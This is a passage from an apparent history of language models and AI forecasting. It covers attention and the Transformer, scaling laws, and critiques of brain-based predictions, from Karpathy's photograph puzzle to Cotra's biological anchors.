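A list of numbers for each word does not represent a whole sentence. In 2014 Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, all at Google, trained one network to take in an English sentence word by word and update a running summary of 8,000 numbers. A second network started from that summary and produced a French sentence, one word at a time. They gave the networks no grammar rules for either language. The system scored 34.8 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with human translations, against 33.3 for a statistical system of the kind descended from IBM's work.

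Early neural translation programs that summarized a sentence before translating it had to fit forty words into the same space as four. In 2014, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio removed that limit with a method they called attention. Their program kept a list of numbers for every English word, and before writing each French word it calculated how much weight to give each list. In 2016 Google began to replace the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network that used attention.

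These programs still had to work through a sentence in order, which wasted most of the power of graphics chips, which can do thousands of calculations at once. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Ashish Vaswani and colleagues at Google introduced the Transformer, a design that dropped the word-by-word summary and kept only attention and some ordinary layers of units. After three and a half days of training on eight chips, it translated English into German better than the best earlier systems.

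In Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", one attention step lets a Transformer use the word "box" when it processes "pen", which a model built on three-word sequences cannot do.

1. The network multiplies the list for each word by three grids of parameters, which gives three new lists. Engineers call them the query, the key and the value. The query for "pen" represents the kind of information that bears on that word, the keys are what the query is compared with, and the values hold the information itself.
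2. It multiplies the query for "pen" by each word's key, number by number, and adds up the products. It divides each total by the square root of the length of the key, which is 2 for a key of four numbers, to stop the scores getting too large.
3. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results, so that the weights add up to one.
4. It adds the values together in proportion to those weights.

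In this example, the query for "pen" is (2, 0, 1, 1). The first number in each value stands for enclosures and the second for writing. All the numbers are invented, and the table leaves out "the" and "was".

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| box | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| in | (0, 3, 1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| pen | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

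The result is 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (3.0, 0.3), which points strongly to an enclosure. If "ink" replaced "box" in the sentence, with the same key but a value of (0, 4), the result would be about (0.3, 3.0). The network adds the result to its list for "pen", so the list differs between the two sentences although the word is the same.

A real model uses hundreds or thousands of numbers per word, and hardly any of them have a meaning as clear as "enclosure". It runs many attention steps side by side and repeats the process over dozens of layers. Backpropagation sets all the grids, so nobody has to program in the fact that the size of a box matters.

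### Next-word training on the web

The Transformer was first built for translation and learned from pairs of translated sentences. OpenAI trained one to predict the next piece of text, so it could learn from any writing. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from about eight million web pages. OpenAI had not trained it to summarise, but it would attempt a summary if given an article followed by "TL;DR:", which people online write before a short version.

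GPT-3 followed in May 2020 with 175 billion parameters and almost the same design. OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A person reading day and night at 250 words a minute would need some 1,700 years to read that much. When a user put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French equivalents, GPT-3 would usually continue the pattern without further training.

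OpenAI had a reason to expect that a model a hundred times larger would be worth the money. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there had trained many language models of different sizes and found that the error fell along a smooth curve:

*L* = (*N* / *N*₀)^−0.076

*L* is the average error for each piece of text, measured as −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the piece that actually came next. *N* is the number of parameters, and *N*₀ is a constant of about 8.8 × 10¹³. The formula assumes that the model has plenty of text and training time. For 1.5 billion parameters it gives an error of about 2.3, which corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten. For 175 billion it gives about 1.6, or one in five. The error falls steadily as parameters are added, but halving it takes roughly 9,000 times as many.

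Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this in 2022. Kaplan's team had concluded that a developer with more computing power should spend most of it on a larger model. Hoffmann's team found that the model and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion, and that the largest models of the day had seen far too little text. Their formula has a separate term for each shortage:

*L* = 1.69 + 406 / *N*^0.34 + 411 / *D*^0.28

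*D* is the number of pieces of text the model is trained on. The 1.69, which has no counterpart in Kaplan's formula, is a minimum error that remains because nobody can predict every next word, however much they have read. DeepMind tested the new formula by training a model called Chinchilla.

| | Parameters | Pieces of text | Error from limited size | Error from limited text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
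| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1,400 billion | 0.08 | 0.16 |

By the formula, Chinchilla should do better than GPT-3 with two fifths of the parameters, and it did beat GPT-3 and other larger models on most tests. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, but Chinchilla is still predicted to do better.

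Both formulas are curves fitted to experiments, and neither explains why the error falls so regularly. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT, offers a partial explanation. A model that uses a thousand numbers per word can keep at most a thousand ideas completely separate, but it has to represent many more, so the ideas overlap and interfere. Doubling the count of numbers per word halves the average interference, and the researchers found that the error in several publicly available language models falls at about that rate. The trend lasted well beyond GPT-3. The essayist Gwern Branwen wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that "the curves have not bent", after other laboratories had built their own large models.

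### What came from brains and what came from engineering

| Ingredient | Origin |
|---|---|
| Units with weighted connections | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts's simplified nerve cells of 1943, and the trainable networks that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in the 1950s |
| Meaning spread over many units | Psychologists who described a concept as a bundle of features, and Hinton's work on how a brain might store one |
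| Backpropagation as used | The chain rule of calculus, which the Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa turned into an efficient computer method in 1970 |
| Attention as used | Machine translation, as a way round the fixed-size summary |
| Predicting the next word | Claude Shannon's information theory, and IBM's work on speech |
| Splitting rare words into common pieces | A method for compressing computer files that Philip Gage published in 1994 |
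| Graphics chips | Video games |

Some of these entries are debatable. David Rumelhart, who popularized backpropagation with Hinton and Ronald Williams in 1986, was a psychologist who wanted to explain how people learn. But the method did not come from observing brains. In 1989 Francis Crick, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected that real neurons do not seem to send error signals back through their connections. Attention takes its name from psychology, but Bahdanau has recalled that the idea came from school translation exercises, in which his eyes moved back and forth between the two texts, and that Bengio added the name late in the work.

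In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, a survey of people who work on language and computers, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) give cognitive science more credit. They say that the ideas of neurons, attention and tokens (the pieces into which a program splits text) came from cognitive science, but that the most cited systems of the time took little else from it, and that all three ideas are much more than fifty years old.

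Ideas about the brain contributed to language models, though some people conclude from the models' success that the brain was irrelevant. As the first two rows of the table show, the networks are made of units that began as a model of nerve cells, and they store what they learn about words in the way Hinton proposed. The brain also gave people a reason to persist with neural networks. Karpathy recalled in an interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast that they were "a niche little subject on the side" when he met Hinton in Toronto. Hinton had studied psychology and kept working on them for decades, largely because he thought brains must learn in a similar way. Statisticians might have arrived at similar programs by another route, but nobody can check that.

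The claim that language models vindicate copying the brain is weak, because the ideas engineers borrowed from it were general and old. They needed none of the detailed findings about the cortex that Hawkins and Markram thought essential. Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had suspected that a network would have to start with the brain's own architecture and connections, but engineers start language models from random numbers. By 2025 Karpathy was describing these systems as a different kind of intelligence from animals, saying "We're not really building animals" (quoted in Willison 2025, *18th October 2025*). When machines began to use language, no one had yet explained how the brain produces it. Brain-first forecasts were therefore wrong about what a machine needs, even if they were right about how slowly neuroscience would move.

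### Karpathy's photograph

While engineers were assembling these pieces, researchers were still predicting what machines would be unable to do. On 22 October 2012, a few weeks after the ImageNet result, Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, described a photograph of Barack Obama. A man is weighing himself in a corridor while Obama, behind him, secretly presses a foot on the scale and other people laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to know how a scale works, that the man cannot see the foot, that people worry about their weight, and that presidents rarely behave like this.

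Karpathy concluded that computers were "very, very far" from this. He thought that getting the right training data would be as much of a problem as making the inferences, and he could not see how anyone would begin to collect examples that teach what a scale does. He did not believe people who argued that much more data and a clever learning method would be enough. He suspected that a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world.

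This forecast has no date and is more about pictures than language. It also involves little biology, since Karpathy appealed to the experience people gain by having a body and not to the mechanisms of the brain. But his reasons can still be checked, and the approach he doubted worked. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, April 2022) described a DeepMind system that answers questions about pictures in conversation. DeepMind kept the parameters of a Chinchilla language model fixed and trained new layers to feed it information from images. The training data came entirely from the web and included 43 million pages that mix words and pictures, and 1.8 billion images with the short descriptions that web designers attach to them. Nobody had to label examples of how scales work, because people had already written about them.

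A Yale course taught the Flamingo model as an attempt at "Karpathy's challenge" (Azerbayev, 2023, *Flamingo*). In March 2023 Karpathy, by then at OpenAI, reported on Twitter that GPT-4 could explain the photograph, although he worried that his own post might have been in its training data. The model had no body, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card*, the company first trained it to predict the next word on text and images from the internet and licensed sources, then adjusted it using people's ratings of its answers. Karpathy had a point about three-dimensional space, though. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, which tested general models from 2024 and 2025, found them considerably better at saying what is in a picture than at working out its geometry.

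### Two years to solve ambiguous pronouns

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described another forecast, this one with a two-year deadline, in his essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. The *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he helped found, announced the essay. According to Yudkowsky, a conference panel of well-known researchers had mostly agreed that machines with general intelligence were very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, one panellist named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them, and another named Winograd schemas.

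A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that readers resolve by common sense. Mind Matters (2020), a website critical of claims about AI, gives the standard example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", it means the demonstrators. A machine that guesses gets half of these right, and the best programs had recently scored between 50 and 60 per cent. The panellist was quite confident that nobody would reach 80 or 90 per cent within two years, whatever technique they used.

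Yudkowsky wrote that within about six weeks of the conference someone could have submitted a paper that reached 70 per cent, and that the panellist might be getting nervous with a year left. The forecast only just held. GPT-2 got about 71 per cent in February 2019, around when the two years ran out. Later that year Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI, trained a language model on some 40,000 similar sentences and reached 90 per cent. That model had no special component for pronouns or common sense.

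The panellist gave a date and made a claim about language but offered no argument from the brain, so the episode is evidence about forecasting in general and provides little about brain-first reasoning. Yudkowsky concluded that "I don't see how to do it" feels the same fifty years before a breakthrough as two years before. He did change his mind about the brain after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a champion at Go in 2016, concluding that the general learning ability of the human cortex was less impressive than he had thought, and easier to match with large amounts of computation.

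### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a language model could not, in principle, learn meaning from text alone, however much it had. They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate by it, and held that this intent is always about something outside language. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that training on it could not teach the relation, just as nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese.

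Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how the person on one island will reply to the person on the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It manages small talk well, and when the other islander describes a new coconut catapult, it can get by with "Cool idea, great job!" But when she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to offer, because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with actual bears or sticks. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar plea, and one reply advised punching the bear with a stick and then running to the shop.

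They based part of their case on studies of children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and English-learning babies picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a person in the room but not from a recording. Children seem to need someone who is paying attention to the same thing as they are. They wrote that "we should not expect machines" to learn meaning from text alone either.

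Bender and Koller's paper meets the language test and half of the biology test, since its argument is based on how people learn and not on how neurons work. Its prediction has no date, but a single machine can refute a claim that something is impossible in principle, and one of the paper's claims was specific enough to check. GPT-2 had completed "Three plus five equals" with answers such as seven, six and ten, and Bender and Koller argued that no model trained only to predict text could do the sum. OpenAI published its GPT-3 results in May 2020, a few weeks before the conference at which they presented the paper. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got 77 per cent of two-digit additions right. With examples, it got all of them right, and about 80 per cent of three-digit additions. OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found fewer than one in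 a hundred, so GPT-3 was not simply repeating sums it had seen.

Bender and Koller's larger claim is harder to settle. Today's assistants can give sensible advice about bears, but their makers have also trained them on people's ratings and usually on pictures, and Bender and Koller had said that such extra signals could teach some meaning. They also wrote that a program would seem to contradict them if it learned from separate collections of text in two languages to translate as well as the best systems, but added that it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. On that interpretation, no translation could count against them. Text from the web would not be a clean test anyway, because it includes many passages printed next to their translations.

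Bender and Koller's evidence about children is still useful, because it suggests that the method by which a machine became fluent does not work for children. Facts about how people learn language are therefore a poor guide to what machines need. The amount of text is probably part of the reason. Bender and Koller thought the amount didn't matter, but GPT-3 could add numbers, and it differed from GPT-2 mainly in its size and the amount of text it was trained on.

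### What language researchers believed in 2022

Michael and colleagues ran their survey in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT appeared. They report on 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues, about 5 per cent of those who qualified. Nearly three quarters of them worked in universities, and Americans were over-represented.

| Statement | Agreed |
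|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% |
| Explicit representations of linguistic structure will be necessary for some important problems | 50% |
| Strong built-in assumptions designed by experts will be necessary for some important problems | 51% |
| One of the five most cited systems in 2030 will probably draw on the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science | 61% |
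| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% |
| A model trained on images and other data as well could do so | 67% |

The respondents, who had been reading about ever larger models, greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues would say scaling was enough. On average they guessed 47 per cent, almost three times the true figure.

Few of these answers predict that machines would have to reproduce the brain before they could use language. The question about built-in assumptions came closest, because its examples included "cognitively-inspired computational primitives" as well as a universal grammar and systems of symbols. Only the prediction about 2030 has a near date, and it is still open. It surprised Michael and colleagues, because the leading systems at the time did not fit the description.

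The answers about linguistic structure look doubtful now. By 2026 the leading models translated, conversed and wrote programs in many languages without explicit grammars or catalogues of word senses. But respondents had agreed only that *some* important problem would need such things, so they could still be right if even one remains unsolved. The 83 per cent who rejected scaling alone can also defend their answer, because developers added training on people's ratings, and later on problems with checkable answers. Whether these counted as "established existing techniques" in 2022 depends on how the phrase is defined, which is a weakness in the question.

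### Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument

The period's clearest prediction that machines would have to reproduce the brain came near its end. *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) argues that a machine equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, reason that human intelligence is an ability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that runs on a computer. Smith says in University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming this would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. The philosopher Simon, in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (2023), called the book formidable and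 its main argument original.

They apply the argument to conversation. What people say depends on their situation, history and aims, which keep changing, so past conversations are not a fair sample of future ones. They conclude that a program that learns from samples will fail at the open-ended talk that people manage easily. They base this forecast about language on biology, and by saying "never" they make it as definite as a forecast with a date.

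Even if nobody can model the brain, the conclusion follows only if a machine must model the brain to do what the brain does. Language models are trained on what people have written and contain no model of anyone's neurons. The point about conversation is stronger because it does not depend on that assumption. But it applies to a program that has to predict exactly what a particular person will say next, as a weather forecaster has to predict the actual weather. Someone in a conversation only needs a fitting reply, of which there are many.

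OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, about three months after the university announced Landgrebe and Smith's book. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute typed conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to play a particular character, the judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that five minutes is too short to show mastery of conversation, and their claim about human intelligence as a whole is still open. But their theory that machines cannot learn to converse from samples of text should have led them to expect a much worse result.

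## 2018 to 2022: the dispute over birds, planes and brains

While engineers were making language models larger, roboticists and forecasters returned to the flight analogy and disagreed about what it showed. Rodney Brooks wrote in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test* (2018) that in each of the previous six weeks somebody had used flight to argue with him about AI, in one of two ways.

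### What planes still cannot do

Some people told Brooks that AI researchers need not care how humans think, because aeroplanes do not imitate birds. He thought this was only partly true. The Wrights took several ideas from birds, and engineers still do, as with the winglets at the wingtips of modern jets. Aeroplanes carry people faster and farther than a more birdlike machine would, but Brooks wrote that "a little more bird would not be all bad", because nobody can fly up from the ground and perch in a tall tree, and the machines that can land almost anywhere are large and very noisy.

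A plane can cross oceans even though it cannot perch. Paul Armer had made the same point in 1960, saying that a plane need not equal a bird in every respect to count as flying. Brooks accepted that a machine might become as intelligent as a person by very unhuman means. He still wanted researchers to study people, because they are the only working example of human-level intelligence and because a machine that resembles them would be easier to live with.

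Some people reminded Brooks that eminent scientists had called flight impossible a few years before the Wrights flew, and suggested that he was making the same mistake. Brooks answered that those scientists had seen machines fail despite seeming to have enough lift and power, and had not realized that the missing piece was control. He considered whether AI had also been missing just one piece, which neural networks might have supplied, but he thought AI still lacked at least a hundred pieces as important as control was to flight.

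Brooks dated other predictions that year, but he neither listed the hundred nor gave a date for them, so nobody can count how many remain. He described two machines that would need many of them. One was a robot that looks after an old man at home for years, lifts him safely, and works out what he means when he can no longer remember the right noun. The other was a planner, with no body, that designs a hospital's dialysis ward and defends its choices to doctors and insurers. He specified that the ward must be the first ever designed, so that nobody could train the planner on existing ones.

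By 2026 language models could do much of what the planner does in conversation. They could read the documents, propose a layout, explain it and change it on request, and they were good at guessing a missing noun. No robot could take over the old man's care. Of Brooks's two examples, machines therefore progressed first on the one that depends on language.

### The same argument about birds and brains

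Daniel Kokotajlo's January 2021 essay contains two imaginary debates between an optimist called Shorty and a doubter called Longs. One is about thinking machines, and the other, in nearly the same words, is about flying machines in the late nineteenth century.

| | Thinking machines, 2021 | Flying machines, late 1800s |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for hope | Brains are giant neural networks, so a giant artificial one may match them | Birds are winged creatures that paddle through the air, so a winged machine that paddles may fly |
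| Differences from nature | The brain may not use backpropagation, and chemistry inside its cells may matter | Birds flap, and the air passing between their feathers may matter |
| What the optimist thinks decisive | Size and training time | Engine power and engine weight |
| Unsolved puzzle | Brains learn from less data, and nobody knows why | Birds soar without flapping, and nobody knows how |
| Reason to expect a long wait | Evolution needed billions of generations to make people | Evolution needed billions of generations to make birds |

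Everything the doubter says about birds was true or reasonable, but people built flying machines anyway. Kokotajlo gives several reasons why brains would be intricate and puzzling even if a plain network ten times their size could do the same work. A brain that large would use far more energy and make birth harder. An animal that needed ten times the experience would have to survive a childhood ten times as long. Evolution was already testing millions of individuals over millions of generations, so it could find clever shortcuts with almost no extra testing. Much of the brain's special structure may also exist to make the animal want to survive and breed, which has nothing to do with how capable it is.

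The effect of such an objection on a forecast can be worked out with some invented numbers. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some ability is near. If it is far off, somebody will certainly point to a feature of the brain that engineers can't reproduce. If it is near, somebody will still do so 95 per cent of the time, since the brain is puzzling either way. After hearing the objection, the forecaster should put the chance that the ability is near at

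0.30 × 0.95 / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 1) = 0.285 / 0.985 ≈ 0.29

The forecast drops from 30 per cent to 29. If people would raise the objection only 20 per cent of the time when the ability was near, hearing it would cut the forecast to about 8 per cent. The size of the drop depends on how surprising the objection would be if the machine were about to arrive. A long list of such objections adds little, because they all arise from evolution's tendency to make complicated things. Ten independent objections would bring the forecast down to about 20 per cent.

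The same calculation does not support the optimist. It leaves the forecaster close to the initial estimate of 30 per cent, and any justification for that figure must rest on other grounds.

### Learning from little data

Kokotajlo set two conditions for an objection, that machines need the feature in question and that engineers will not find it soon. He tried to build an objection that met both from the fact that people learn from far less data than machines do.

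He answers the weak version, which goes no further than this, by pointing to the energy that flying takes. AI Impacts (2020) compared how far animals and machines move each kilogram of their weight per joule of energy. The average figure is about 2.2 metres for a wandering albatross and about 0.08 metres for the Wrights' later Model B. A bird that used energy as inefficiently as the Model B would starve, but the plane was useful because people could carry fuel for it.

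The stronger version has an argument for each condition. First, a machine that transforms the world probably needs to learn efficiently. Call centres and lorry driving produce plenty of data, but such a machine would have to run companies or design new chips, and there are few examples of those to learn from. A slow learner would also make expensive mistakes, and its skills would be out of date by the time it had them. Second, researchers have tried for decades to build machines that learn efficiently, and it has proved hard. Larger networks need less data, but if the trend continues, even networks hundreds of times larger would need more data than people do. A search through possible designs might take about as much effort as evolution did.

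Kokotajlo thought this was a good argument but did not accept it. He had made up its factual claims because they sounded plausible, and he suspected that some were false. One looked doubtful within the year, when the program EfficientZero learned a set of Atari games from about two hours of play on each and did better than a human tester on more than half of them. The first condition did not hold for language. GPT-3 was trained on vastly more words than any child hears, which was possible because people had already written them.

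### Engines or control

Kokotajlo also offered evidence that his optimist would have been right about flight. Before he had any data, he guessed that people would fly soon after engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. He looked up the Wrights' motor and found that it was close. He then hired an assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, and the resulting graph shows engines reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are rough, because many of the steam figures are for whole locomotives rather than the engine alone, and the line for birds comes from one species.

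He concluded that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade. But Brooks thought the early doubters had missed control. The figures for the Wrights' machine can be used to test how much each view explains.

The Wright brothers' machine weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, including a 200-pound engine that produced 12 horsepower. If they had had to use the lightest steam engine of 1886, which weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, the same power would have required a 720-pound engine.

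1. A 12-horsepower engine would have weighed 720 pounds and brought the total to 1,270.
2. On the same wings a heavier machine must fly faster, and the power it needs rises as its weight to the power 1.5. At 1,270 pounds it would have needed about 26 horsepower.
3. An engine of 26 horsepower would have brought the total to 2,110 pounds, which needs about 57 horsepower, and so on without end.

Each extra horsepower adds more weight than it can lift. With those wings, a plane can fly only if its engine weighs less than about 28 pounds per horsepower. Octave Chanute's figures fall from 60 pounds in 1886 to 10 in 1901. If the decline was the same percentage each year, they passed 28 in about 1892. Larger wings would have made that date somewhat earlier, but not as early as the 1870s.

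Kokotajlo is right that engines ruled out flight in the earlier decades, when they were too weak for their weight to get such a machine off the ground, however well the pilot could balance it. Engines do not explain the eleven years from 1892 to 1903, or why the Wrights flew and Langley did not, even though his engine produced four times as much power for its weight. Control explains those years much better, though launching accidents may have contributed to Langley's failure. The two sides were describing the same history at different scales. A forecaster trying to predict the decade of the first flight needed the engine data, while an investor choosing between Langley and the Wrights needed to know about control.

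Kokotajlo also claimed that brute force reduces the need for insight. With engines a hundred times as powerful, he said, people could have flown in very crude craft even if the Wrights had never lived. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity to steady it, though he later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not steady such a craft. His mistake was about control, which Brooks said people overlook, and it shows that power can lift a machine without keeping it upright.

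Neural networks fit the engine story fairly well. Hinton had his method in the 1980s, but it did little until computers were fast enough. But flight is a single case, and Kokotajlo chose it because it suited his argument, as he more or less acknowledged. He called it weak evidence and wanted somebody to study other inventions with an obvious counterpart in nature. Nuclear fusion would be a less encouraging example. The Sun proves that it works, and physicists have known for decades that it takes enough heat, pressure and control, but no power station yet runs on it. Flight also seems to be an easier problem than language, since insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved it separately, whereas only one living species talks.

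*When Planes Fly Better than Birds* (Banerjee, 2025) still uses the analogy, citing DeepMind's Go and protein-folding programs and GPT-style models as machines that succeed without human-like reasoning, much as aircraft succeed without flapping. It also raises a difficulty that Kokotajlo's essay leaves out. Physicists understand the laws that govern a wing, and it is fairly clear what counts as flying well, but intelligence depends on goals and values, and people want machines to be safe and comprehensible as well as effective. This is close to Brooks's reason for wanting machines that resemble us. It is a reason to prefer a human-like design, but it has no bearing on whether a different one would work.

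### Complicated mechanisms with simple jobs

Kokotajlo explained why the brain would be puzzling. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* (2020), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like AI, had argued that much of the puzzle does not matter to engineers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the whole range of human mental abilities.

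One of Byrnes's examples is a cluster of about thirty nerve cells that produces a steady rhythm in a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists have mapped its connections and studied it for decades but still cannot fully explain how it works, although a programmer can write a steady rhythm in one line of code. Another example is a circuit that a researcher evolved on a chip in 1996 by keeping the versions that worked best. It used only 37 logic gates and relied on stray electrical effects that no designer would have chosen.

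Byrnes concludes that how the brain does something may be hopelessly complicated, but that the useful part of what it does has to be simple enough for people to understand and program. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, which he takes to be a fairly uniform learning machine, and much less so for the older parts that hold instincts. He even thinks the main principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a worm with a hundred neurons, because any detail of the worm might be an adaptation to some rare event in its life.

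This answers the complexity brake and Koch's estimate of ten million years, which both concern the work of explaining the mechanism. Byrnes could therefore agree with neuroscientists who expected that work to take centuries and still guess that AGI was a few decades away. He admitted that the guess was a gut feeling and that many better-informed people disagreed.

Engineers then built machines that use language fluently, but their method only partly fits his argument. He was right that they would not have to explain how the brain works. But they also did not find a simple account of what the brain does with language, and nobody has written one as ordinary code.

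### From one brain's speed to all of evolution

Other forecasters used the brain only to estimate how much computing power strong AI would need. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec used the retina, the best understood part of the visual system, to estimate that the whole brain does about 10¹³ operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and strong AI to arrive with them. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, but strong AI had not arrived by 2010. In 2001, Kurzweil used the same method to estimate 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, two thousand times Moravec's figure.

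Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a brain, but not to train one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to account for training in a 2020 draft report that forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, and then when somebody would be able and willing to pay for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, describes the six anchors she used to estimate the compute, each based on a different biological quantity.

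| Anchor | What it takes from biology |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation one brain does between birth and the age of 32 |
| Neural network (three versions) | The brain's speed, with the amount of training worked out from scaling laws |
| Genome | The information in the human genome, as a guide to the number of parameters |
| Evolution | All the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons |

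The three neural network anchors differ in how long the machine must work on a task before it gets feedback. If a brain-sized network does 10¹⁵ operations for each second of thought and needs 10¹³ rounds of practice, training takes 10²⁸ operations when each round lasts a second, 3.6 × 10³¹ when it lasts an hour, and about 3 × 10³⁵ when it lasts a year. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

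Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90 per cent and kept 10 per cent for the chance that all were too low. She then estimated how quickly chips would get cheaper, budgets would grow and better methods would reduce the computation required. *Biological Anchors*, a post on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she found a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

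Moravec and Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough, and assumed that people would find software to use it. Neither thought that a machine must work the way the brain does, so their forecasts could succeed or fail without anyone discovering how the brain works. On his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky drew a more modest conclusion that needs fewer assumptions, which was that within about a decade people would probably have models comparable in size to the brain for the first time.

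In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast to about 2040, with a 15 per cent chance by 2030. Her main reason was that she now required less of the AI. AI that could do most of the work of AI research would speed up everything else, and it might learn that work from short tasks. A smaller change pushed her forecast later, and it shows a problem with basing a model's size on the brain's. DeepMind's Chinchilla result meant that good models could be trained with less computation, but it also called for more text at any given size. Because Cotra had already fixed her hypothetical model at the size of the brain, training it now took more computation. A reader objected that a more efficient method should not push a forecast later. The objection is right unless one assumes that evolution trained the brain in about the most efficient way possible.

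### Twenty watts

The most hostile review, Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), attacked the whole method. Most of it is a dialogue in which he argues with imagined versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy, so their replies are his guesses at what they would say.

Yudkowsky's central comparison was with energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everybody knows that chips and brains use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of computation, and that people take comparisons of computation seriously only because they know so little about it.

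Eliezer Yudkowsky said the date when advanced AI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about making minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first but not the other two, and ignorance of either makes the predicted date unreliable. Because knowledge only accumulates, he expected the computation required to keep falling, so a calculation based on the methods of 2020 would give too late a date. He also noted that Cotra's median forecast was thirty years away, the interval that the writer Charles Platt had long before said AI forecasts always give.

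Yudkowsky's imagined Open Philanthropy makes some good replies. One is that Cotra's model already accounted for better methods by assuming they would halve the computation required every two or three years. Yudkowsky answered that new ideas do not reduce the computation required at a steady rate. If they did, someone in 2006 could have matched any neural network of 2021 with about fifty times the computing power, but the methods of 2006 would not have worked even with that much.

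The imagined opponents then ask how he can call the estimate worthless and also be sure that its date is too late. He concedes that the complaint is partly fair and settles for two separate opinions, that the method gives almost no information about the date and that he himself expects an earlier one. He also admits that in 1999, as a teenager, he named 2020 as the most realistic year for a self-improving AI to surpass people.

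Karnofsky replied that month that Yudkowsky had misread the report. He said it did not assume that AI would come from the training methods of the day. It was useful for putting limits on the date, because if those methods would be enough by the 2050s, something better might be enough sooner. That claim is weaker than a median of 2052 suggests, but it holds up better against the comparison with watts. It still depends on the brain-sized network working, which Yudkowsky doubted.

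### How the anchors fared

In February 2026 Alexander revisited the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra had come close on how fast companies would increase their spending and how fast computation would get cheaper, but had badly underestimated how fast methods would improve. She relied mostly on one paper, which had found that the computation required to match a 2012 image-recognition program halved about every 16 months. She thought progress towards a transformative system would be slower, and assumed gains of about 30 per cent a year. Later measurements put the gains at about 200 per cent a year.

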